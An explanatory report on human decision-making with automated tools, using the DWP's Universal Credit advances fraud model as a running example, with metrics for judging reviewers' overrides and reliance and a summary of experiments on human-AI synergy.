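# How well people decide with automated tools, and how regulators assess it

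## Decisions made by people with automated tools

In a hybrid decision system, a person and an automated tool both contribute to one decision. Judges see risk scores before they decide on bail, radiologists read scans on which software has marked suspect regions, and lenders, recruiters and benefits staff work from rankings or warnings that software produces. The person usually makes the final decision. Such systems are still spreading. In November 2026 the UK's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), was testing an AI model that selects claims for review, and said that staff would make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

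The reviewer in such a system is the person, such as a caseworker, judge or clinician, who sees the tool's output and makes the decision, or who checks the decision. Computer scientists often describe the tool and the reviewer as two predictors working on the same case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) represents the tool as a function of the recorded data, X, and the reviewer as a function of both X and the reviewer's expertise, Z. A reviewer who checks the tool considers X, Z and the tool's prediction, then accepts or rejects the prediction. The reviewer can therefore improve on the tool by interpreting X better or by drawing on Z, but can also make things worse by rejecting a correct prediction.

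### The benefits office, step by step

A benefits office may pay advances to new applicants who cannot wait for their first regular payment. Because some requests are fraudulent, a program flags suspicious ones and a caseworker decides whether to pay. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a tool of this kind since around 2022, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. The department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes most of these steps. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25.

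Developers trained the program on the outcomes of past requests. The recorded outcome may be only what an earlier caseworker decided, so the data already includes human judgement. The program uses the details of a new request to compute a score, which in the DWP's case is the probability that the request is fraudulent.

Managers decide which scores count as suspicious by setting a threshold. The program flags claims above it for review, and the office pays claims below it without asking a caseworker. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also puts more honest applicants under suspicion. Managers cannot decide from statistics alone how many honest applicants it is acceptable to delay in order to catch one fraudster.

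A caseworker might see a tool's output as a number, a red banner or a list of reasons, or might see just another file in the queue. DWP staff receive no risk rating, are not told that the model generated the referral, and get control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones. The department describes this as a safeguard against human bias. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated tool. A reviewer who does see the output has to tell good advice from bad, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) identifies that burden as a weakness of having the program judge first and a person review its output. The paper proposes that the person and the program first judge each case independently, with a human approving the final choice.

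After the tool flags a claim, the caseworker reads the file, may ask the applicant for a document, and pays or refuses the claim. Paying a flagged claim is an override, a decision that departs from the tool's output. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so an override rate can't be judged without knowing which flags were mistaken.

Refused applicants can appeal through the DWP's standard process, and the DWP has no separate process for cases the model flagged. Appeals can reveal wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments, because a fraudster who was paid will not complain.

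### Gates and switches

The office could give its caseworker three quite different jobs. The caseworker could decide each flagged claim, using the program's output as advice. The caseworker could monitor a screen while the program pays and refuses claims on its own, and step in when something looks wrong. Or the caseworker could review last month's automatic decisions and ask for a new threshold or a retrained model. People use "human in the loop" and "human oversight" loosely for all three.

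*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies people's roles in automated decisions by what would happen without them. A person's role is constitutive if no decision could take effect without them, which makes them a "gate" that every case must pass through. The role is corrective if the process would reach a decision anyway and the person can prevent, modify or override it, which makes them a "switch". A small design choice can move a person from one role to the other. In a well-known scale of automation published in 2000, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale treats this difference as one more increment of machine authority, while Baum and Laux treat it as a change from a constitutive role to a corrective one. For example, if a caseworker is out at lunch, a payment that needs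 their approval is held up, but one they can only veto goes through.

On this account, a mandatory sign-off counts as constitutive, however routine it has become. Corrective roles differ by whether the review happens before or after the decision takes effect. A caseworker who reviews a day's decisions in a batch before the office releases them can still change each one. After release, the review can only change how the program treats later claims. Baum and Laux also recognise correction in advance, where someone sets limits on what the program may do and revises them based on how it behaves. The manager who sets and revisits the office's threshold is an example.

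Whether a person takes part in every decision made with the DWP's tool depends on what counts as "the decision". The department's ultimate safeguard is that "there is always a human intervention and decision". For flagged requests, this means a caseworker must act before the request can proceed. But the department also compares their payment times with those of requests that are "approved automatically", which don't need a caseworker. Applicants lose nothing by automatic approval, and any cost of missed fraud falls on public funds.

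Requiring a person to approve an automated decision does not guarantee that the person will think about it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices where the two differed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Data-protection lawyers test for "meaningful human involvement", which requires that a person took part in substance and not only in form.

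Human oversight means monitoring a tool in use, with the power to disregard, override, reverse or stop it. Baum and Laux class it as corrective. They say the overseer must be in the right position, systematically prepared, and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks, so someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement does not qualify.

Often the same person has to use a tool and oversee it. A caseworker who decides benefit claims may also be the only one placed to notice that the program has begun to flag everybody from one postcode. Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process can lose the critical distance needed to oversee it. They describe how an alarm system's predictions have reshaped intensive-care clinicians' own sense of danger. A caseworker who has handled only flagged claims for two years could likewise come to share the program's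 idea of what fraud looks like. One remedy is to add an overseer who does not do the task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee it. In its hospital example, a radiologist reads the flagged scan, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and safety officers watch for drift in the tool. The benefits office would need at least a team leader who samples the caseworkers' decisions.

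### What the person is for

Legislators who require a person in the process rarely say what that person should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible roles in *Humans in the Loop*, and argue that nobody can assess whether adding the human worked unless the role is stated. Four aims come up often in decisions like those of the benefits office, and success means something different for each.

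Accuracy is the most obvious measure of how well people decide with automated tools. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a program called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, which is still a very high error rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the reviewers helped. Testing accuracy requires the correct answer for each decision (the ground truth) and a comparison between the tool alone, the person alone and the two together.

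A person may also be included to adapt a general rule to individual circumstances. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Because such cases are rare, an average error rate can hide how well the reviewer handles them. A better test is whether the reviewer spotted the unusual cases and left the ordinary ones alone, since making exceptions for everyone gives up the fairness of treating like cases alike.

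Dignity is harder to measure because an error rate does not capture it. On the strong view, a machine's decision about something important in a person's life reduces that person to an object, and having a human decide shows respect whatever the outcome. On the weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human helps by doing something specific, such as hearing the applicant's side or giving reasons that the applicant can contest. An assessor would have to check whether applicants got a hearing and whether the person who heard them could have changed the result.

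Accountability requires someone who can answer for the decision, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that designers or managers were better placed to prevent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) concludes that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and calls for the law to assign responsibility in ways that avoid scapegoating. The test is to take a wrong decision and trace who could have stopped it, which a signature on the file does not show.

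Some of the remaining roles have little to do with good decisions. A person may be there to slow a process down, to preserve a job, or just to show that somebody did something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve that last purpose. A caseworker who halves the number of claims an office can process makes it less efficient, but has succeeded if the role was to slow the process down.

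### Sound tools and poor decisions

Regulators mostly examine the tool. A system-level risk assessment covers the risks of a tool and its intended use, usually before anyone deploys it. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a conformity assessment shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before the provider (the organisation that supplies it) puts it on the market for deployers (the organisations that use it). Suppose the benefits office's program passes such an assessment with good marks, but the caseworkers are short of time and refuse every claim it flags. They then wrongly refuse the minority of flagged claims that are honest, even though the tool is sound. Suppose instead that a mediocre program flags far too many people, but patient caseworkers clear nearly all who did nothing wrong. The program might fail its assessment even though most applicants got the right decision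 after a short delay.

The EDPS cautions against counting on people to correct a flawed program. Such programs often make subtle errors that even well-trained reviewers miss, and an organisation that trusts its staff to catch everything may neglect to test the program. Examining the tool alone does not show how well people decide with it, but Punzi and colleagues observe that the usual performance metrics measure only the tool.

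A tool's risk depends partly on how the reviewer uses it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes two dimensions of risk, the weight given to the system's output relative to other evidence and the consequences of a wrong decision. A flag that a caseworker treats as one of ten pieces of evidence carries less risk than the same flag treated as decisive. Before deployment, an assessor has to guess how caseworkers will treat it.

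Such an assessment omits human decision quality, which is how good the reviewer's choices are given the available information and tool output. Judging it by outcome can give a different result from judging it by procedure. A reviewer may carelessly refuse someone who happens to be a fraudster, or document an approval well but base it on poor evidence. For this reason, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) defines judgement quality as distinct from both eventual success, which luck affects, and compliance with procedure, and says researchers should assess outcome and justification separately.

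*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, counts the model's flag on a request as correct if the human decision-maker then refuses payment. By this measure, the model is 2.9 times as effective as a control sample at finding fraudulent requests. But the assessment treats caseworkers' decisions as correct, so it does not measure how often they are wrong, and a caseworker who wrongly refuses an honest applicant flagged by the model improves the model's score. The figures are more trustworthy because staff do not see the risk rating, which could itself have led them to refuse more requests.

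The DWP's model flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests at only 0.58 times the rate for the younger group. The DWP concluded that the model was working less well than it should for some age groups, and decided to retrain it. That conclusion is probably right, and it would mean that caseworkers were approving honest older applicants whom the model had wrongly flagged. But the numbers would look the same if caseworkers were too lenient with older people or too harsh with younger ones.

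The assessment also found that the model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, while staff refused the two groups' flagged requests at about the same rate. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors EU citizens' rights in the country, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and sought assurances from the department about the tool. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had taken no further action.

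An independent check of which requests are fraudulent would help to separate the tool's errors from the caseworkers'. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament, the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025), wrote that the DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. Schofield credits the model with finding around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years that staff went on to reject, but a count of rejections cannot show how many of those applicants were honest.

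## How the quality of the human part is measured

If the benefits office had an independent check showing whether each claim should be paid or refused, it could calculate accuracy, the share of correct decisions, for the caseworker, the tool and the two together.

A caseworker might be right 80 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time with an automated tool. The tool has helped the caseworker, but if the tool alone is also right 90 percent of the time, the office would lose no accuracy by letting it decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses "complementarity" to mean that the final decisions are better than they would be without the human. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" for a combination that beats both the person alone and the tool alone. The two tests can give different answers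 only when the person alone is better than the tool.

Joint accuracy is a poor measure of the person, because much of it comes from the tool. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, met this problem in designing job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant. A candidate can paste in the question and send back the assistant's answer, and they call the success rate of that strategy the AI floor. In their model, the candidate's chance of getting a question right is

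P = c + (1 − c)F

where c is the floor and F is the chance that the candidate can do the human part. The floor reduces what each question reveals about the candidate to a fraction, 1 − c/P, of what it would otherwise be. For a reviewer who is right 92.1 percent of the time with a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, the fraction is about 0.02. A thousand decisions then reveal about as much about the reviewer as 23 would if copying the tool never worked. The model also assumes that nobody does worse than copying, which is too kind to some reviewers.

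### Good and bad overrides

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes/no cases, a tool gets 100 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding the tool always corrects the answer if the tool was wrong and always introduces an error if it was right. Two reviewers, A and B, each decide every case with the tool's output visible.

| | Tool alone | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | – | 60 | 30 |
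| Right outputs overridden (of 900) | – | 90 | 9 |
| Override rate | – | 15% | 3.9% |
| Errors left | 100 | 130 | 79 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 92.1% |

B removes about a fifth of the tool's errors. A catches twice as many of the tool's mistakes as B does, but leaves more errors in total than the tool would have made alone. An inspector who saw only the override rates would probably prefer A, who seems to be thinking independently, and might suspect B of rubber-stamping.

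The override rate is very weak evidence of accuracy unless it is close to zero. A's 150 overrides could have left as few as 50 errors, if they included every wrong output, or as many as 250, if they were all of correct outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which people follow two-thirds of the recommendations of a tool that is right two-thirds of the time. Their decisions could be right in anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent of cases. A very low override rate limits how much the reviewer can improve accuracy. Someone who overrides 1 percent of outputs can raise it by at most one percentage point.

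Two other rates are more useful. Let h be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. A has h = 60/100 = 0.6 and f = 90/900 = 0.1. B has h = 0.3 and f = 0.01. Perfectly appropriate reliance means h = 1 and f = 0.

Neither rate is enough alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect h, and one who accepts everything has a perfect f. To combine them, write e for the tool's error rate. The errors that remain after review are the wrong outputs the reviewer missed plus the right outputs the reviewer spoiled:

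remaining error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The reviewer improves on the tool if this is smaller than e, which happens when eh is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the condition for a gain is

h/f > (1 − e)/e

Here the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A's ratio is 6 and B's is 30, so only B meets the condition. The condition means that more than half of a reviewer's overrides must be correct. A was correct in 60 of 150 overrides, or 40 percent, and B in 30 of 39, or 77 percent.

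The ratio of h to f that a reviewer needs in order to help rises steeply as tools get more accurate. With a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases, the ratio has to exceed 99. If B kept the same h and f, B would turn that tool's 10 errors per thousand cases into about 17. After an office upgrades its software, reviewers who used to reduce errors could therefore start adding them, even if they work just as carefully. The office would struggle to notice, because ten errors are too few to estimate h reliably. Some testers plant errors for this reason.

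Improved accuracy does not always mean improved judgement either. In the example, someone who overrides 15 percent of outputs at random would leave 220 errors, while cutting the random overrides to 5 percent would leave 140. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (2023), an earlier paper by Schoeffer and colleagues, makes this point about "blind" adherence. It adds that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even though one makes people follow the tool more and the other less. A training course that raises a team's accuracy may have taught its members only to agree with the tool more often.

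### Unequal costs

The condition above treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving a wrong output in place costs k times as much as overriding a right one. The condition becomes

h/f > (1 − e)/(ke)

When all 1,000 cases are claims that the tool has flagged as fraudulent, the office refuses an honest applicant if a reviewer accepts a wrong flag, and pays a fraudster if a reviewer overrides a correct one. If the office considers the refusal five times as bad as the payment, the bar drops from 9 to 1.8, and both reviewers clear it. With each payment to a fraudster counted as one unit of harm, the tool causes 500 units alone, 359 with reviewer B and 290 with reviewer A.

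So A is now the better reviewer. A does better than the tool once k exceeds 1.5, and better than B once k exceeds 2.7. Ranking the two reviewers requires deciding how bad it is to refuse an honest person, and an assessor who reports plain accuracy has implicitly set k to 1.

A tool that clears some claims and flags others complicates this, because overriding a clearance risks the opposite mistake from overriding a flag. The office would need h, f and the costs separately for each kind of output. Some errors may also be too serious for gains elsewhere to offset. Peh and colleagues cap a candidate's mark after a serious failure instead of deducting points, so good work elsewhere cannot make up for it.

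### Spotting errors and being ready to object

One person might be worse than another at recognising the tool's errors, or might recognise them equally well but object on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee tools, treating an error in the tool's output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well the person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

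In the standard model, every output looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Right outputs vary around a low value and wrong outputs around a higher one, in two bell curves that overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The reviewer objects whenever an output looks more wrong than some fixed level, the criterion, written c (a different quantity from the AI floor) and measured from the midpoint between the curves. Both come from h and f:

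d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. For A, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and c is 0.51. For B, d′ is −0.52 + 2.33 = 1.80 and c is 1.43. B appears somewhat better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and is much more reluctant to object.

The model also gives the best criterion for a given sensitivity. When all errors are equally serious, it is the natural logarithm of (1 − e)/e, divided by d′, which for A is 1.43. Moving to the best criterion would cut the errors A leaves from 130 to about 87, but those B leaves only from 79 to 78. Most of the gap between the two reviewers therefore comes from A's readiness to object, so training A to spot errors would address the smaller problem. The difference in sensitivity may not be real. It is 0.27, with a standard error of about 0.23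 if A and B saw separate sets of cases, so a thousand cases each are too few to show that B is better at spotting errors.

The best criterion also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If leaving a wrong output in place is five times as bad as objecting to a correct one, B does worse than A only because B objects too rarely. By lowering the criterion to about 0.33, B could reduce the harm from 359 units to about 240, below A's 290. An office might therefore reduce harm considerably by telling its staff which mistakes matter more, even if no one gets better at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones.

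Designers can unintentionally shift the criterion, which is how much evidence people require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the tool, do not reveal whether a change in the interaction design has caused such a shift. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person classifying cases with the help of an alarm, and finds that the optimal person uses two criteria rather than one. A caseworker in the benefits office would therefore need less evidence to call a claim fraudulent if the tool flagged it than if the tool cleared it. Caseworkers who don't know whether the tool flagged a claim, like those at the DWP, can't make that adjustment.

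The signal detection formulas assume bell curves of equal width. They also can't give a finite d′ if a reviewer never changes a right output to a wrong one, because z(0) is minus infinity, so analysts add a fraction of a case to the counts. More importantly, a low d′ doesn't show whether the reviewer or the working conditions are at fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the cues to a problem are accessible and timely from whether the person notices them. A caseworker might fail to notice that a flag is wrong through inattention, or because the payslip that would have cleared the applicant never appeared on the screen. An office that treats d′ as a personal score may retrain people when it should fix the screen.

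### Appropriate reliance and the first answer

Many researchers ask people to decide before they see the tool's output and again afterwards, to find out whether the tool changed anyone's mind. A third reviewer, C, is the caseworker with 80 percent accuracy alone. C gets 200 of the 1,000 cases wrong at first. The tool is right in 150 of these and wrong in the other 50. In another 50 cases, C is right and the tool is wrong.

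After seeing the output, C switches to the tool's answer in 120 of the 150 cases where that helps, and sticks to the original answer in 30 of the 50 cases where the tool is wrong and C was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two common measures for this behaviour:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

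C scores 120/150 = 0.8 and 30/50 = 0.6, where a perfect reviewer would score 1 on both. Despite these seemingly good scores, C's final answers contain 100 errors, as many as the tool makes alone.

Half of those errors count in neither measure. In these 50 cases, C and the tool were both wrong from the start, so C had no disagreement to resolve. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe how three schools of measurement classify each combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Under the traditional view, someone who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong has over-relied on the tool. Under the view behind C's two scores, the case does not count. Under a third view, which looks at the influence of the technology, it is "detrimental reliance". Two studies using different views could report opposite trends from the same data.

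Combining the scores into a ratio can mislead too. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people take correct advice by the rate at which they take wrong advice. C's ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Calculated over all cases, a similar ratio would be 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for A and 0.99/0.7 = 1.41 for B, which puts A ahead although B makes far fewer errors. The ratio leaves out how often the tool is wrong, so it doesn't show how rarely an override could help.

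The two-answer design also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no stage where the person decides alone, and that people may anchor on their first answer. Yet 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design.

### The rational benchmark

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. A person can meet it reliably only with hindsight. If a tool is right in 95 percent of cases that look like the current one, following it is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. The definition also gives contradictory diagnoses. When a person with a tool does better than the person alone but worse than the tool alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. But researchers who count the mistakes often find that most came from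 accepting wrong advice, which they call relying on it too much.

Their alternative is to compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the tool's recommendation. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be correct given that information, and chooses the better one. Its score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the tool or always following the person's first answer, whichever is higher. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most the person can add.

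C's baseline is the 900 correct decisions that would come from always following the tool. If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement between C and the tool, the rational decision-maker would get everything right except the 50 cases in which both were wrong, so the benchmark is 950. C could have added at most 50 correct decisions to the tool's score but added none.

Guo and colleagues split this loss in two. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the tool's answer. C and the tool disagree in 200 cases, and C sides with the tool in 140 of them, or 70 percent. The rational decision-maker would do so in 150, or 75 percent, so C relies on the tool slightly too little. If the rational decision-maker also had to side with the tool in exactly 140 disagreements, but could choose which, the score would be 940, which is 10 lower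 than without that restriction. These 10 correct decisions are C's reliance loss, which comes from relying on the tool too little. The remaining 40 are the discrimination loss, which comes from siding with the tool in the wrong cases. Urging C to trust the tool more would therefore address at most a fifth of the total loss.

Guo and colleagues used the split to reinterpret earlier research. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from the US law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants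 that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. No participant could have shown much synergy, however well they reasoned. An assessor who calculated the benchmark first would have seen this and chosen another test.

The benchmark is hard to estimate. C's 950 is correct only if the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, but some honest claims may look exactly like fraudulent ones. Nearly all real files are also different, so there is little data on how often the tool is right about files like the one under review. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the outcome of each file as knowable, and a lower bound by grouping similar files and estimating the best choice for each group. If the bounds are far apart, it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the reviewer. The method also requires a correct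 answer for every case and the person's first answer, which isn't normally available in everyday work.

### Time, evidence and reasons

Process measures can be used without knowing the correct answer. An office can record how long a caseworker spends on a claim, which documents they open and what reasons they write down. It gets the results the same day and can immediately spot some failures, such as a caseworker approving a forty-page file in three seconds without reading it.

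Regulators assess both the results of human oversight and the conditions under which people exercise it. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and separately considers whether the overseer is empowered and positioned to monitor the system. Turchi and colleagues want evaluators to ask whether people keep their autonomy or become rubber-stampers, and whether anyone can later trace who contributed what to a decision. These questions matter to a person who lost a benefit even if the decision was right.

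Taking more time doesn't always improve decisions. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who took longer were better at keeping a correct answer when given wrong advice, but were also more likely to reject correct advice that would have fixed their own mistake. They seem to have been more willing to disagree with advice rather than better at spotting errors. If a tool is right nine times in ten, an office that sets a minimum time per claim could end up with more errors.

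Records of the evidence consulted have a similar weakness, since a log shows that someone opened a document, not that they understood it. An experienced caseworker may also need only two documents where a new caseworker needs ten. Logs are more convincing when a particular step is essential. Peh and colleagues cite results from one medical school's practical exams, in which many students with high overall marks, who would have passed on an average score, had missed actions essential to patient safety. In a benefits office, the essential step might be checking whether a document that would clear the applicant is already on file.

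Written reasons are the best evidence that a caseworker used information the tool did not have, such as a phone call that explained an odd bank transfer. They are weaker evidence of how the caseworker decided, because people can write a plausible justification for a choice they have already made. The same sentence in every file suggests that nobody is thinking about individual cases.

An assessor can also examine the reviewer's position before any decisions are made. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person needs four things to oversee a system effectively: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For a caseworker, these would mean being able to stop a refusal, knowing enough to see when one is wrong, being alert and free enough to act, and wanting to prevent wrong refusals more than to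 meet a quota. DWP caseworkers, who aren't told that a model referred the claim, would lack epistemic access if their job were to oversee the model. The four conditions explain why a reviewer might be unable to help, but a reviewer who meets them all could still catch only 30 percent of the tool's errors, as B does.

### Cases without an agreed right answer

All the measures from accuracy to the rational benchmark depend on knowing the correct decision. Sometimes a correct decision exists but nobody observes what it was. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if the judge grants bail.

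In other cases the assessor has to choose what counts as correct. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments in which people predicted what defendants would do. Some studies scored the predictions against any new arrest within two years, others only against arrests for violent crime, and others included failure to appear in court. A judge who predicts missed hearings well might predict violence poorly, so whether that judge counts as accurate could depend on the outcome chosen. None of these outcomes shows whether detention was justified. For online comments, studies have used other people's consensus on what is toxic as the correct answer, so a reviewer with a well-founded minority view is marked wrong.

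How well people spot unfair outputs is harder still to measure. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection can describe it, but that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, notes significant debate about how to express fairness even as a formal property of a model. In the DWP's figures on nationality, flag rates were unequal but refusal rates among flagged requests were similar. A reviewer who objected to this pattern would have found a real error if fairness requires similar flag rates, but would have raised a false alarm if it requires flags to be equally reliable for both groups and the refusals were correct. The same judgments would therefore give the reviewer a different h and f under each standard.

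A caseworker who handles one file at a time could not see this pattern, because it shows only across many cases. Caseworkers can also introduce unfairness that the tool did not have. If they override wrong flags on applicants who resemble them but let other wrong flags stand, the decisions will be unequal even if the tool has the same error rates for every group. Calculating h and f for each group would reveal this, but only where the office knows which flags were wrong.

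Researchers have looked for ways to assess people's decisions without using the correct answer. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes one, which it calls behaviour-based measurement. This method treats the tool's stated confidence as a sign of how far to trust it, and checks whether people follow high-confidence advice more than low-confidence advice. It fails when the tool gives wrong advice with high confidence, which is when the office most needs a reviewer. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) proposes a machine-learning method to assess bias in people's decisions where correct labels are scarce.

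An office can also estimate a minimum error rate by giving the same files to two caseworkers who don't confer. If a yes/no question has a correct answer and the two disagree, one of them must be wrong. Disagreement on 20 percent of files therefore means that their error rates average at least 10 percent, even if nobody finds out who was right. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the same training or the same wrong flag may have led both caseworkers to the same mistake.

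## Controlled experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Experimenters choose cases whose correct answers are already known, such as scans of patients whose diagnosis surgeons later confirmed. They can then score the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported all three scores, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

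Their meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for several tasks. Their AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score.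 On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so in either one people needed a ratio of h to f above 2.7 to improve on the AI. Only those who classified birds achieved this. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

Tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of benefit claims do, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

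Comparing a person and an AI working together with whichever of them scored higher alone puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. When the two are about equally good, luck has often slightly raised the higher score. This can't explain a loss as large as the one in tasks where the AI was clearly better.

### Stronger models

The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI, and the loss showed signs of shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23 alone.

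Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the 2024 review's, so the result does not show that the loss has grown.

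Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* include a score for the AI alone, so the finding about synergy comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the literature. The agents may also have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, it covers much older models than the ones people now use.

People using a model can still outperform it, even when the model is better than they are alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people worked with either GPT-4o, which scored 71 percent alone, or Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39 percent. GPT-4o alone did better than the average person, but people using it did better still. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which they couldn't have done by copying its answers. The paper attributes this to a skill that includes drawing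 useful material out of the AI and checking it for errors. A caseworker who sees only a red banner has no way to draw more material out of the tool.

In medicine, access to a strong model has sometimes made little difference. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomised trial in which some physicians could use a language model alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

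Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, suspected that the physicians had not known how to use the model. They customised GPT-4 to compare its assessment of a case with the clinician's and comment on the differences. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when the AI gave its assessment after they did, and 85 percent when it gave its assessment first. The paper reports the AI's score alone as 87 percent in the main results and 90 percent in the abstract. Having the AI go first closed most of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but clinicians with the AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

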